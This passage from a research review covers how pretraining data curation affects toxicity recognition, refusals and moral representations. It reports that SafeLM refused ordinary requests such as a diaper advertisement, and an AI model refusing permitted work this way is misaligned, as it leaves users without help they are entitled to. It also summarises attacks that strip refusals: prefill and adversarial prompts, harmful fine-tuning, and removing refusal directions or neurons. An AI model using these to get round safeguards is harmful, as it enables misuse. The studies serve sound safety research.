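General-purpose curation can unintentionally strengthen or weaken a model's dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford first trained models on the standard FineWeb corpus, but even those with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests. They switched to FineWeb-Edu so that there would be enough medical knowledge to remove. Much dual-use text is also scientific or educational, so FineWeb-Edu's classifier probably increases its share of the training data.

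A quality classifier can partly cancel a topic filter by raising the share of documents on a dangerous subject. If the classifier raises that share fivefold, a topic filter that then removes 98% of those documents leaves a tenth of the original share, instead of the fiftieth it would leave without the classifier. Deduplication can also strengthen a model's dual-use knowledge, as it did for cybersecurity in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

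Other steps can instead remove dangerous knowledge by accident. Reflection AI chose not to use standard heuristic filters on technical text. A developer who did use them might remove a lot of dual-use knowledge, along with most other technical knowledge, without noticing.

These choices also affect how well a topic filter seems to work. The corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered had already passed through DCLM's quality classifier, and they deliberately chose an annealing mixture that would improve the unfiltered model's score on WMDP-Bio. With a different mixture, the unfiltered model might have learned much less, and the filter would have had less to remove. Researchers could measure the accidental effect simply by running the papers behind WMDP-Bio, and web pages on the same subjects, through several ordinary pipelines and counting what survives, but none of these studies did so.

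## Removing toxic text and the ability to recognize it

Developers filter out dangerous knowledge so that a model doesn't learn it. Filtering out abusive text this way is less useful, because a chatbot or moderation tool has to recognize an insult to respond to it well. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) gave early evidence that toxicity filters weaken this ability.

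"A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" scored every document in two open corpora, C4 and the Pile, with Perspective, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to contain insults, threats, profanity or attacks on a group. The study removed the documents above a cutoff and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. It also tried an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores. Each model was then fine-tuned on labeled examples and tested on how well it identified offensive text. The table shows how each filter changed the results for C4, relative to a model trained on the full corpus.

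| Documents removed | Data kept | Recognizing toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Any word on the C4 blocklist | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

The losses behind this average varied by test set. Under the strictest filter, the score on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. On the last round of DynaHate, which people wrote to fool classifiers, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The filtered models could still detect most toxic text, but they missed more of the difficult cases, even after fine-tuning on labeled examples.

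Losing data probably doesn't explain why the strictest filter weakened recognition, although that filter removed 39% of the data. The inverse filter also removed data but gave the best recognition scores on all four tests, and a quality filter improved recognition while removing more than half of C4. The quality filter also made the models' output more toxic, which fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality classifiers keep flagged sentences at a higher rate than other sentences. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per filter, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

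One recommendation is for developers to pretrain a model in a way that protects its ability to recognize toxic text, then reduce its toxic output afterwards. This works only if later training can remove the toxicity the model has learned.

### Why a rare concept is hard to isolate

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed that toxic text makes toxicity easier to remove later. Their argument starts with how a network stores concepts. It can represent a feature, such as whether a text is insulting, as a direction in the space of its internal activity. If there are more features than dimensions, some features have to share directions, which researchers call superposition. Li and colleagues measure how much feature i overlaps with the others by its entanglement:

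Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The result is 0 if the feature is at right angles to every other feature, and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions are as hard to change separately as identical ones.

Suppose a network has to represent three features as lines in a plane. If it spaces the lines evenly, they are 60 degrees apart and each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If it puts two of them 20 degrees apart and the third as far from both as possible, the third has an entanglement of 0.17, but the other two have 0.94.

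Entanglement matters for steering, in which a developer shifts the model's activations along a feature's direction while the model generates text. A shift of size s along vᵢ also moves feature j by s(vᵢ · vⱼ). If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.9, reducing it by 10 units changes some other feature by 9 units, and the model could need that feature for ordinary writing.

Li and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects entanglement by training tiny networks on sequences from three artificial sources. The networks had four dimensions in which to store 12 features. Features from the source with the least data were more entangled than the others. As the researchers added data from that source, the entanglement of its features fell sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8. The maximum is 1, so even the scarcest features were at most about 0.2 above that average.

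Gu and colleagues' explanation of why models skip rare facts suggests a reason for this result, which Li and colleagues do not derive. Confusing a rare feature with another raises the average loss very little, so training puts little pressure on the model to separate them.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) found a related pattern in real models. The more often a subject and an object, such as France and Paris, appeared together in the pretraining data, the better a linear rule described how the model connected them. This is a correlation across facts, so it doesn't prove that frequency causes the more linear representation.

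### Adding text from a toxic forum

Li and colleagues then trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme and abusive discussion. They kept C4 at about 20 billion tokens and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models at each step. General ability hardly changed. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%.

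Li and colleagues used probes to measure how clearly the models represented toxicity. Each probe was a linear classifier that labeled text as toxic or harmless using only the activity of one attention head. Average probe accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. The gain is small, but more heads reached high accuracy, which matters because the steering method acts only on the 30 most accurate heads. The researchers did not calculate entanglement in these models, so the probes are the only link to the toy experiment.

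The table shows Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' writing on two sets of prompts. The loss is on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means steering damaged the model's general ability.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
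| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model that had trained on 4chan was more toxic by default than the model that had not, but it was less toxic when both were given the same instruction or steering.

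Strong steering raised perplexity by 84% in the model with 4chan text in its training data and by 32% in the clean model, so comparing them at the same steering strength makes the 4chan model look better than it should. Comparing medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one is fairer, because their losses were then similar. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The researchers had trained the probes on ToxiGen, which may explain part of the advantage there.

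The extra damage is also some evidence against the entanglement explanation. If toxicity had a more separate direction in the 4chan model, steering should have disturbed other abilities less. But the same strength setting may have steered that model more strongly, so the result doesn't rule the explanation out.

More persuasive evidence comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the model with 10% 4chan text scored 27.5 and 13.0. The two models' losses were nearly the same. Supervised fine-tuning alone made much less difference (39.3 against 37.6 on ToxiGen).

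With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the pretraining data. It rose at higher shares but remained below the clean model's. After DPO, it was lowest at 10–15%. One plausible explanation is that the model without steering or DPO keeps getting more toxic as 4chan's share rises, while each additional post does less to improve its ability to recognize toxicity. Li and colleagues expect the best proportion to differ for other models.

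### Does easier to steer mean safer?

Steering changes what a model writes without removing what it has learned. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a steered two-billion-parameter model could still answer questions about toxic concepts coherently. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the steering and get the more toxic base model. Filtering may not protect a model for long either, since O'Brien and colleagues found that models pretrained without harmful text were not consistently harder to retrain into harmful behavior.

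Li and colleagues also tested an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the clean model and 82% against the model with 10% 4chan text. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. With samples of 200, that 7.5-point gap could easily be chance, and it appeared only at the steering strength that damaged the 4chan model most.

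Adding 4chan posts is also very different from leaving out a toxicity filter, because most toxic pages on the ordinary web are probably milder than 4chan. Mendu and colleagues found some toxic pages in C4, so Li and colleagues' clean model had already trained on toxic text. Longpre and colleagues' experiments are closer to the choice developers usually face, but they didn't test whether later training could remove the extra toxicity.

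The effect may also depend on the size of the corpus. In Li and colleagues' best mixture, 4chan supplied about 2.2 billion tokens, which would be 0.016% of the distinct tokens in Reflection AI's corpus for Beam. A corpus that large may contain enough toxic examples even after filtering, unless their share matters more than their number, but nobody has tested this for toxicity.

### Later experiments

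No one appears to have published a repeat of Li and colleagues' full experiment, but other researchers have confirmed part of it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) replaced about 5% of the last four billion tokens in a one-billion-parameter model's pretraining with Reddit posts that a toxicity filter had rejected. Probes then classified toxic comments more accurately, but the model also wrote more toxic text.

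Wang and colleagues ran a control that Li and colleagues' experiment lacked. They trained another model on only the harmless sentences from the same posts, and its recognition of toxicity did not improve. The benefit therefore came from the toxic sentences, not just from adding informal forum writing.

Wang and colleagues also found a way to teach a model to recognize toxicity with little extra toxic output. They applied loss masking, which Rathi and Radford used on medical text, to toxic words. The model isn't trained to predict the toxic words, but it is still trained to predict the harmless words that follow, and the toxic words often help with that. Models trained this way recognized toxicity better than the model trained normally on the same posts, and they kept an advantage after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues left resistance to attacks for future work.

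A second approach is to pair harmful text with criticism of it. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a one-billion-parameter model on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy received harmful scenarios and unsafe drafts together with critiques or revisions, and another received ordinary web text. After identical fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. The same general DPO training then lowered the refusal rate by 24 percentage points in the first copy and 32 in the second.

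This result supports the idea that training on text about harm can help a model behave well later. It doesn't show that the harmful text was necessary, because Lu and colleagues didn't test the critiques alone. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) also adds context to harmful text, but combines this with filtering.

### Recognizing a harm and being able to cause it

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the case for filtering out dangerous knowledge, because recognizing a harm and knowing how to cause it can require different text. A bank clerk who knows nothing about locks can still suspect that someone who asks how to open the vault at night is planning a burglary. But to recognize an obscure ethnic slur, the clerk probably needs to have seen or heard it before.

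Examples of abusive language are themselves harmful. A post that shows how people use a slur contains the slur, and a model that learns to predict such posts also learns to write them. Text that helps a model recognize harm is easier to separate from text that helps it cause harm when the subject is weapons. News reports and laws describe attacks and explain why they are wrong, usually without giving a working procedure. A filter that removes only the procedures could leave a model able to recognize a dangerous request but unable to fulfill it. This would fit O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that bad data helps with tendencies but not with precise facts.

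Rathi and Radford tested part of this idea with their medical filter. They taught their largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. But the model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

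Rathi and Radford think removing tokens makes refusal easier because the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. A model can't recognize toxic text this way, since most words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences.

The filtered models were, however, worse than the unfiltered one at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A model that knows little about a field can learn to refuse all questions about it, but may not be able to tell which ones are dangerous. This matters most when a user supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt, because the model may then be able to help without recognizing the danger.

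Loss masking is therefore better suited to toxicity than to dangerous knowledge. A model can still learn about a masked token from the words around it. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on profiles of invented authors with the names masked. The model used the names in only 4% of its answers, but it answered 21% of questions about the invented authors fully correctly, compared with 3.5% before training. Rathi and Radford's largest models needed less than a quarter as much text to relearn medicine after masking as they did after removal.

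## Refusals

A model learns most of its refusals in post-training, but some appear earlier. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions, and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and the chat versions refused 90%. Both refused an average of 3% of a set of harmless instructions.

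The rate varies a lot between models. On a different set of harmful requests, *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured 48% for the base version of Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B.

A base model's refusal rate also depends on the prompt. In the discussion under Kissane and colleagues' post, someone reported that Pythia, an open 12-billion-parameter model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt labeled the two speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, Pythia refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand or be able to help. One commenter pointed out that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". A base model's refusal rate therefore partly reflects how it predicts a certain character would behave, which it could learn from novels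 or customer service pages as well as from chatbot text.

### Does post-training build on these refusals?

For each model, Kissane and colleagues computed a "refusal direction", the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests. Adding this direction to the base models' activity made them refuse over 88% of harmful requests. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 but did not stop them in the third model, LLaMA 1. Directions taken from the chat versions also worked in the base versions, so the researchers concluded that post-training had strengthened a mechanism Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 already had.

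Yu and colleagues searched three base models for a small set of neurons that could produce refusals by itself. In each model, they found a set containing less than 1% of the neurons. Switching it off cut refusals to below 1% and raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 33–48% to 88–91%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had much less effect. However, the search rewarded any set that produced refusals and whose removal produced compliance, so it may have partly assembled a mechanism instead of finding an existing one. Repeated searches at the same checkpoint returned sets with an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.26.

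Evidence from another model suggests that post-training builds most of the refusal mechanism. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the refusal directions of OLMo-3-7B before and after post-training. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, where 0 would mean no relation. That is about twice the similarity a matched random comparison would produce, so the base model had a weak precursor. Over 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining, the precursor settled into its final form but came no closer to the direction that post-training later created. By contrast, the model's directions for moral content were almost complete before post-training began.

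These results can all be true, because a base model may refuse through one mechanism and post-training may add another that produces similar sentences. The low overlap between Yu and colleagues' sets of neurons suggests that a model can produce the same refusal in several ways. The models also had different pretraining data, and the developers of Qwen and Gemma disclosed little about theirs.

### Chatbot answers on the web

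Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted many of its answers online, including refusals. Kissane and colleagues chose LLaMA 1 because its web text predates ChatGPT. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 often refused in the style of a chat model. Chatbot text in the newer corpora could explain this difference. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, so the researchers don't consider the comparison conclusive.

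Filtering could also explain some refusals. Google removed "unwanted or unsafe utterances" from Gemma 2's pretraining data, and a commenter suggested that this left refusal as the likeliest continuation of a harmful request. The commenter later withdrew the suggestion because LLaMA 1 refused too, but filtering could still change the share of refusals in the data, depending on the type of filter. Suppose 100 pages contain a harmful request, and the person responding complies in 80 and refuses in 20. A filter that removes 90% of the compliant pages and 10% of the refusing ones leaves 8 and 18, so the share of refusals rises from 20% to 69%. A topic filter that removes 90% of both kinds leaves the share at 20%, with only two refusals to learn from.

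Ordinary curation probably doesn't remove all chatbot refusals. A sentence like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is far shorter than the 50-token minimum that Lee and colleagues set for removing repeated passages. MinHash compares whole documents, so it would keep two saved conversations about different requests even if both ended with the same refusal. Length rules would remove a page that contained only a short refusal. The DCLM quality classifier might even favor saved conversations, because its examples of good text included instructions with answers.

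The only relevant count appears to be a small one by Lu and colleagues, who sampled 4,000 documents from each of six corpora and searched for phrases that assistants typically use to refuse. The DCLM text still contained a noticeable number, although it had already been deduplicated and filtered for quality. But people also write "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" in ordinary messages, so the count doesn't show how many documents quoted a chatbot. The researchers also had no count from before curation, so a retention rate can't be calculated.

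### Filtering alone, and what to add to it

*Safety Pretraining* describes the most detailed attempt to put refusals into a pretraining corpus on purpose. The researchers scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and treated them in different ways:

- Documents with a score of 0 stayed as they were.
- Llama 3.1 8B, an existing chat model, rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
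- Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses, gives a reason and, where possible, offers an alternative.
- The chat model also turned these dialogues into articles about why the behavior is wrong, which the paper calls moral education.

The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this text and gave them all the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. After this tuning, the main models they compared complied with almost no harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Even harmless training like this tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

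| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe by five points. The paper attributes this to the model never having seen unsafe patterns, which fits the finding that models trained without toxic text are worse at recognizing it. But the strict filter also removed a lot of other information, and the ablation didn't include a model trained on a random subset of the same size, so part of the difference could come from the reduced variety of text.

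The additions clearly helped, but the researchers added them in a fixed order, so the ablation can't show how much each would help alone. The rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B, had been through safety training, so the new models may have benefited from imitating its cautious style as well as from reading about harm.

### When to add it

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether timing matters. The team overlaps with that of *Safety Pretraining* and used the same rewritten texts and dialogues. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Three models trained on a mixture containing this material, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of training, and saw only safe documents before that. A fourth model trained only on safe documents throughout.

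With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe documents was the least safe of the four base models, and those that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest. After fine-tuning on math problems, the model that switched at 20% did best. The comparison includes no model trained on unfiltered text, so it shows only that safe documents alone are worse than safe documents plus refusals and explanations. The earlier ablation provides the evidence that safe documents alone can be worse than an ordinary corpus.

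The researchers had marked harmful pretraining text with a warning tag. When they used a generation method that discards possible continuations if the model predicts the tag will come next, the best starting time changed to 0% in most tests, probably because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant.

The four models also saw different amounts of the new material. A model that switched at 0% trained on the mixture for 600 billion tokens, compared with 240 billion for one that switched at 60%. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity can't be the whole explanation, since the models that saw the most weren't consistently the safest. But the error bars on their safety results come from repeatedly sampling answers, so they don't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the pretraining.

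### Refusing too much

A model can work out harmful answers even when a filter has removed them from its training data. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, showed this in an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. They removed harmful texts, which they defined as those that started from a dangerous effect and named a drug that causes it. The model could still read about side effects, and it learned to reverse the relation. After they trained it to refuse harmful questions, it still named a correct drug 31% of the time when they forced its answers to start with a harmless word or marker. Fine-tuning on harmless questions raised this to 43%. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect solved the problem, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from about 73% to 54%.

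Li and colleagues therefore tried to teach models to check what they write. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, uses a small classifier to label each stretch of about 100 words in the pretraining corpus "Safe" or "Unsafe", and inserts the label after the stretch. Each document ends at its first "Unsafe" label, so the model learns to stop there. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text and included the same labels in its instruction-tuning data.

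In the next test, an attacker wrote the first few characters of a harmful answer and the model had to continue. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the model complied.

| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64% |
| Yes | No | 65% |
| No | Yes | 18% |
| Yes | Yes | 7% |

In this test, the verdicts in the pretraining text helped only if post-training used them too. They also gave little protection to a model whose weights are public. When the developer no longer controlled the fine-tuning data and the prompt format, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from 7% to 79.5%.

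The same paper contains evidence that adding refusals to pretraining can make a model refuse harmless requests. Li and colleagues tested SafeLM, the public model from *Safety Pretraining*, on 300 everyday requests. A judging model rated 88.7% of its answers helpful, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 96.0% for the model with safety verdicts. SafeLM scored 13.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary model and 28.1% for the model with verdicts. SafeLM refused to write an advertisement for diapers, and it refused to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate.

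*Safety Pretraining* had reported no such drawback on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. The two results are hard to compare because the studies used different requests and different ordinary models. SafeLM was also instruction-tuned differently from Li and colleagues' models, so its refusals may not come from pretraining. Its answers beat an older model's in 38% of comparisons, while the ordinary model's did so in 23%, so SafeLM wasn't worse overall.

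Attack success rates from different papers are even less comparable. *Safety Pretraining* reported a 44% success rate for an ordinary base model given a set of harmful sentences to complete, while Li and colleagues reported 9.9% for theirs on the same set. The models had different training data, and the papers may have used different judges to score the answers.

### The last 500 million tokens

Lu and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining text more cleanly. The web and safety copies described earlier were two of six, all made from an OLMo-2 model that had already trained on 49 billion tokens. The copies differed only in the source of their last 500 million tokens:

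- educational web text from FineWeb-Edu
- filtered web text from DCLM
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text
- writing about norms and how AI models should behave
- safety text (harmful scenarios and drafts with critiques or revisions)

After identical instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, all six models looked nearly the same. The web and safety copies were within about one point of each other on general ability, instruction following, and refusals. DPO then removed many of the refusals, even though its 60,000 answer pairs were chosen for general quality and not to change refusals. The table shows the drop in refusals, in percentage points, for each of three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three runs. It also includes a model that was instruction-tuned without first training on the extra 500 million tokens.

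| Test | No extra text | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety copy refused slightly less than the web copy before DPO and more after it. The pattern also appeared with reinforcement learning on arithmetic instead of DPO. Both copies learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers equally well, but the web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 6.1. With Pythia in place of OLMo-2, DPO removed 25.3 points from the web copy and 10.5 from the safety copy.

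A developer who tested these models only after instruction tuning would have missed the effect. If a curation step damages refusals, the damage may become visible only after further training.

Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if any of ten phrases appeared in its first 300 characters. This method can miss refusals with unusual wording and can count answers that apologize and then comply. To check it, they scored a new set of answers with WildGuard, a trained classifier, and its labels matched the phrase method's on 97–99% of them. The safety copy's advantage was 9.3 points by the phrase method and 8.2 points by WildGuard.

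The advantage applied to harmless requests too. The safety copy kept 13.5 points more of its refusals than the web copy did on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of acceptable requests that sound suspicious, and 11.3 points more on a matching set of toxic requests. It kept a general tendency to refuse but did not get better at distinguishing which requests should be refused. WildGuard's ratings also showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

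Refusal phrases alone don't explain the protection. The text about norms contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent benefit. The DCLM text, with its leftover refusal phrases, didn't help either. Lu and colleagues suspect that the protection comes from training on harmful scenarios together with critiques. If so, counting phrases like "I cannot" before and after a curation step would be a poor way to estimate its effect on refusals.

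### Order, repetition and deduplication

Lu and colleagues tested whether order matters by training two models on the same DCLM and safety text in opposite orders. DPO reduced refusal by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first, which was no better than training on web text alone. Sam and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because every model that received safety material in their experiment kept receiving it until the end of pretraining.

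Most web text is spread throughout pretraining, so refusals that a filter removes from it may matter less than those in the final stage. Developers usually choose the data for that stage separately, so they can restore what earlier steps removed.

The repetition test bears directly on deduplication. The safety corpus had only 219 million distinct tokens, so the model went through it 2.3 times to reach 500 million. The researchers repeated the experiment with a single pass and compared the average loss of refusals across the three tests:

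| Final text | Tokens | Refusal lost |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 500 million | 32.8 points |
| Safety text, 2.3 passes | 500 million | 23.6 points |
| Safety text, one pass | 219 million | 24.4 points |

One pass kept about 91% of the protection (8.3 of 9.1 points) with less than half of the tokens, so extra copies of the same documents added very little here. Deduplication might therefore do little harm to refusals as long as it leaves one copy of each distinct example. The test doesn't cover a refusal that appears thousands of times on the web, or semantic deduplication that treats different refusals as the same and deletes most of them.

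Further reductions in the amount of safety text had a larger effect. At the same starting point, 50 million tokens still gave clear protection, but 5 million gave almost none.

### A small share of a long training run

The protection was also smaller when the model had already trained for longer. Training on 500 million tokens of safety text gave 9.1 points of protection after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 points after 504 billion, and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure is uncertain because it varied by 4.5 points between runs.

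This supports the idea that share of the training data matters more for refusals than for Souly and colleagues' trigger phrases, because refusals compete with many ordinary examples of people answering requests. But a model trained on 4 trillion tokens differs in other ways too. After DPO, its web copy still refused about 85% of harmful requests on average, compared with about 57% for the copy made after 49 billion tokens, so safety text had less room to raise the longer-trained model's refusal rate.

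If refusals depend on safety text's share of the training data, protecting them in a current model would take a lot of text. Even 0.1% of Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens is about 24 billion tokens, and a developer using Lu and colleagues' corpus would have to repeat it more than 100 times to reach that amount. Synthetic text could supply the rest. *Safety Pretraining*, for example, produced about 100 billion tokens of rewritten documents.

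All the models in these pretraining experiments had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and most had 1 to 2 billion. The researchers also added large amounts of text written or chosen for safety, while ordinary curation removes an unknown number of scattered refusals. A pharmacist's explanation for turning down a customer may teach a model much less than a dialogue designed to teach refusal, so losing it might do little harm. No one appears to have removed only the naturally occurring refusals from a web corpus, trained a model on the rest, and tested it before and after preference training.

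## Moral judgment and text about how AI behaves

Most of a model's refusal behavior comes from post-training, but a model can already distinguish moral from neutral content by the end of pretraining. Pretraining data may therefore matter more for moral judgment than for refusal. The evidence is strongest for simple distinctions and much weaker for the hard cases that pruning might remove.

### Moral distinctions before post-training

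In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they collected about 200 short scenarios, averaged the model's internal activity on them, and subtracted its average activity on comparison scenarios, such as breaches of ordinary social conventions. The difference is a direction for that concern.

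They then measured how far Reddit posts lay along each direction. In all 35 combinations of base model and concern, posts that people had labeled with the concern scored higher than the comparison group. The separation may have been weak, though, because the paper reports only that every combination scored above 0.55 at its best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

When Yu and colleagues shifted a model's activity along one of these directions, its answers to a moral questionnaire moved steadily the expected way in 68 of 70 cases. Post-training made the direction for care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B but made the directions for all five concerns less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B.

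Reblitz-Richardson studied when such directions form, using 25 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B from before and after post-training. After 1,000 training steps, the directions for moral content had a cosine similarity of 0.87 to those of the finished base model, and by the end of pretraining this had reached 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages barely changed them. Since the directions form so early, curation would probably have to remove a very large amount of ordinary moral text to keep them from forming.

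### What a probe can show

A probe can reach high accuracy just by detecting individual words. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested this in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, using a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and two kinds of sentence pairs. In the first, one loaded word changes, such as "betrayed" instead of "greeted". Probes averaged 76% on these pairs after 1,000 pretraining steps. In the second, a mild word changes and the rest of the sentence gives it moral meaning, as when someone gives the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. Probes reached 70% on these pairs after about 5,000 steps, or roughly 10 billion tokens.

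The finished model combined words into a moral meaning. A probe trained on three types of the harder sentences classified a fourth type with 85% accuracy, although the types shared almost none of the words that decide the answer. A classifier that only counted words reached 60%.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports probes with 100% peak accuracy on six kinds of moral content, but each test set had only 8 to 16 examples. Even a probe that gets 16 out of 16 right could have a true accuracy as low as 79%.

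Decoding a distinction is also much easier than judging a hard case well. A probe shows at most that the information is present, and the sentences in these tests are short and mostly have obvious answers. In a real dilemma, a model has to find the decisive detail in a long account, weigh it against everything else, and base its answer on the result.

A model that represents moral content may not use it when it acts. In the OLMo-3 study, Reblitz-Richardson swapped internal activity between matched requests and measured how much of the effect remained when the swap included only moral content. The effect was 66% as large for moral judgments but only 24% as large for refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals depended on moral content about as much as judgments did.

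Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. They asked each model about each dilemma once for every human judgment of it. The models came close to the human split when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the proportion of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human proportion by about 34 percentage points, because the models often gave the same verdict every time.

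This consistency doesn't prove that the models judged badly, since one thoughtful person asked the same question 30 times would also answer consistently. But the models' reasons were narrower too. Their ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's top ten. The models had already been through post-training, so the comparison can't show which stage of training caused the narrowness.

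### Tracing moral answers to the corpus

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tried to find the training text behind a model's moral answers. They tested 13 models in six languages and found large differences between languages. On dilemmas that native speakers had judged in each language, the average F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

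They then searched OLMo-2-32B's public training data for passages with the same wording as the model's answers. For English answers, over 90% of the matching documents came from DCLM's filtered web text. The share was 72–78% for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, about half for Chinese, and 18% for Russian.

Matching text doesn't prove that DCLM's filter shaped the model's moral views. DCLM is by far the largest source in OLMo-2's training data, so it would supply most of the matches for almost any English answer. Many of the Chinese matches came from StarCoder, a collection of computer code and an unlikely source of moral views. Only about 3% of the words in the English answers were part of a matched passage, and correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training data almost equally.

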